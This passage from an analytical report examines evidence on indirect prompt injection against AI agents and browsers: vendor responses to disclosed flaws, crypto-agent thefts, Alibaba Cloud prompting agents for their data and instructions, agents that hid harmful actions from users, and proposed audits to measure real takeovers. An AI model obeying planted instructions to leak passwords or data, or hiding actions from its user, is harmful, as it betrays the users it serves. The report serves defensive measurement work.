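| Perplexity | Declined the report | Closed the report without acting |
| Anthropic | Didn't reply | Attempted a fix, which LayerX says failed |
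| Google, Microsoft and Brave | Discussed the findings with the researchers | Not tested |
| Mozilla (Firefox) | Didn't reply | Not tested |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | Not tested | Didn't reply |

Mascellino's article appeared in June 2026, but LayerX had informed the companies of its findings between October 2025 and January 2026, according to The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*. The test therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's later finding that no browser attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with auto mode. It does show that six products already in use could fail in the same way.

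A company may respond differently from one report to the next. When the security firm Zenity demonstrated a different attack on Comet, Perplexity fixed the underlying problem and required more confirmation for sensitive actions, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The password manager 1Password also added ways to restrict what it fills in automatically.

Demonstrations often come without a success rate. A demonstration needs to work only once, so readers can't tell from a list of successful ones how often a product would fail. OpenAI does give a rate for an injection that outside researchers reported in 2025. It worked in 50% of tests when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, a high enough rate to make it a serious flaw.

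### Compromises and losses

Evidence of real victims is much scarcer, and a good deal of it involves cryptocurrency. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, describes an attacker who took about $150,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. About 80% of the money came back after holders of the affected currency identified the attacker, leaving a loss of around $30,000.

Giskard blames prompt injection combined with "excessive agency", which means giving an agent more power to act than it should have. The case shows that such attacks can cost money. It is weaker evidence about the clinic, because the clinic's agent has no public wallet that a stranger can immediately profit from.

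*Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, an article by the makers of a security scanner, reports at least six incidents in 18 months in which attackers drained cryptocurrency from the agents that controlled it, and says that nobody keeps a public list of such incidents. The figure is a minimum for thefts from one kind of agent and does not measure how many injections came through web pages and files.

The most notable injection case in the news from October to early December 2026 involved a large company rather than a criminal. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions, as a measure against abuse. The company said it would stop, which confirms that it sent the prompts but not that any agent complied. Its motive resembles that of the defensive messages Khodayari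 and colleagues found, although asking for a visitor's data goes well beyond asking whether it is an AI.

Incident labels can make it hard to tell whether a case had a victim. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), another AI-generated entry, says flaws in Microsoft and Salesforce agents were "exploited in practice". That phrase could describe a criminal stealing a customer's records or a researcher extracting test data.

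### Why there are so few known victims

One explanation is that attackers have had little reason to try prompt injection. Google points out that people used to regard it as exotic and difficult, and that AI systems often couldn't reliably carry out a malicious action even after a successful injection. A criminal who already makes money from ordinary phishing would gain little by switching to a method that works on fewer targets.

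The text on the live web fits this explanation well. 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. About two thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained planted instructions then. People who made a living from these attacks would probably revise them more often.

The other explanation is that attacks succeed and nobody hears about them. Agents in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena often hid a harmful action from the user, and Zscaler's scammer asked for sums a victim might overlook. A clinic that discovered a leak might not trace it to a web page, or might prefer not to publicise it. Companies don't always help publicise flaws either. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrated data theft on real products but didn't name them, because the vendors declined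 to coordinate on disclosure.

The prominence of cryptocurrency among the known losses also fits this second explanation. Anyone can see a theft from a public wallet, whereas a stolen medical file leaves no public trace, so we would expect to hear mostly about wallets even if injections were equally common in both settings. But criminals may simply prefer wallets because stealing from them yields money immediately, so this pattern doesn't show which explanation is correct.

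The first explanation probably fits the open web better. Underreporting by victims can't explain why so few pages in a large archive try to steal anything, although some pages may be missed because they show their instructions only to agents. For email and private documents, there is hardly any evidence either way. Some attackers may also be failing because models resist them or product safeguards block the action.

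The low numbers are not a reliable forecast, because agents now have access to more accounts and can complete longer tasks, which makes a successful takeover worth more. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents this way. Test results indicate what could happen if skilled attackers took an interest, but they can't predict when that will be.

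### Reports that could settle the question

Companies that run agents have the best evidence, because their logs can show what an agent read and what it did next. An independent auditor could examine a large random sample of runs, with protections for users' privacy, and count how many contained hostile text and how many ended in a takeover. The auditor could then check which takeovers the victims had already reported:

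reporting rate = takeovers that victims had reported / takeovers that the audit found

If an audit of a million runs found 20 takeovers and victims had reported one of them, the true number of incidents would be about twenty times the number reported. If the audit found none, the true takeover rate would probably be below three in a million, provided the auditor could recognise a takeover. That isn't guaranteed, since the AI judge in *INFUSE* missed some takeovers that people had identified.

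The combination of results would be more informative than either count alone.

| Hostile text in the sample | Takeovers in the sample | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Rare | Few attackers are trying |
| Common | Rare | Attackers are trying, but mostly failing |
| Rare or common | Many more than victims reported | Successful attacks are going unnoticed or unreported |

Auditors should report results separately for web pages, email and shared documents, because combining them could hide a high rate in email behind a low rate on the web. They should also repeat the audit, because attackers' incentives can change quickly.

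Regulators could collect evidence from victims. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Spain's data protection agency disclosed what it called the country's first personal data breach powered by agentic AI. Nothing indicates that this was an injection, but the disclosure shows that regulators can make breaches involving AI agents public. They could use breach forms to ask whether an AI agent had access to the data and what outside content it had read beforehand.

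Public incident databases would be easier to improve. Their maintainers should label each entry as planted text, a demonstration, a confirmed compromise or a measured loss, and identify the original report so that nobody counts the same case twice. For a measured loss, they should also record the amount and how much the victim recovered.
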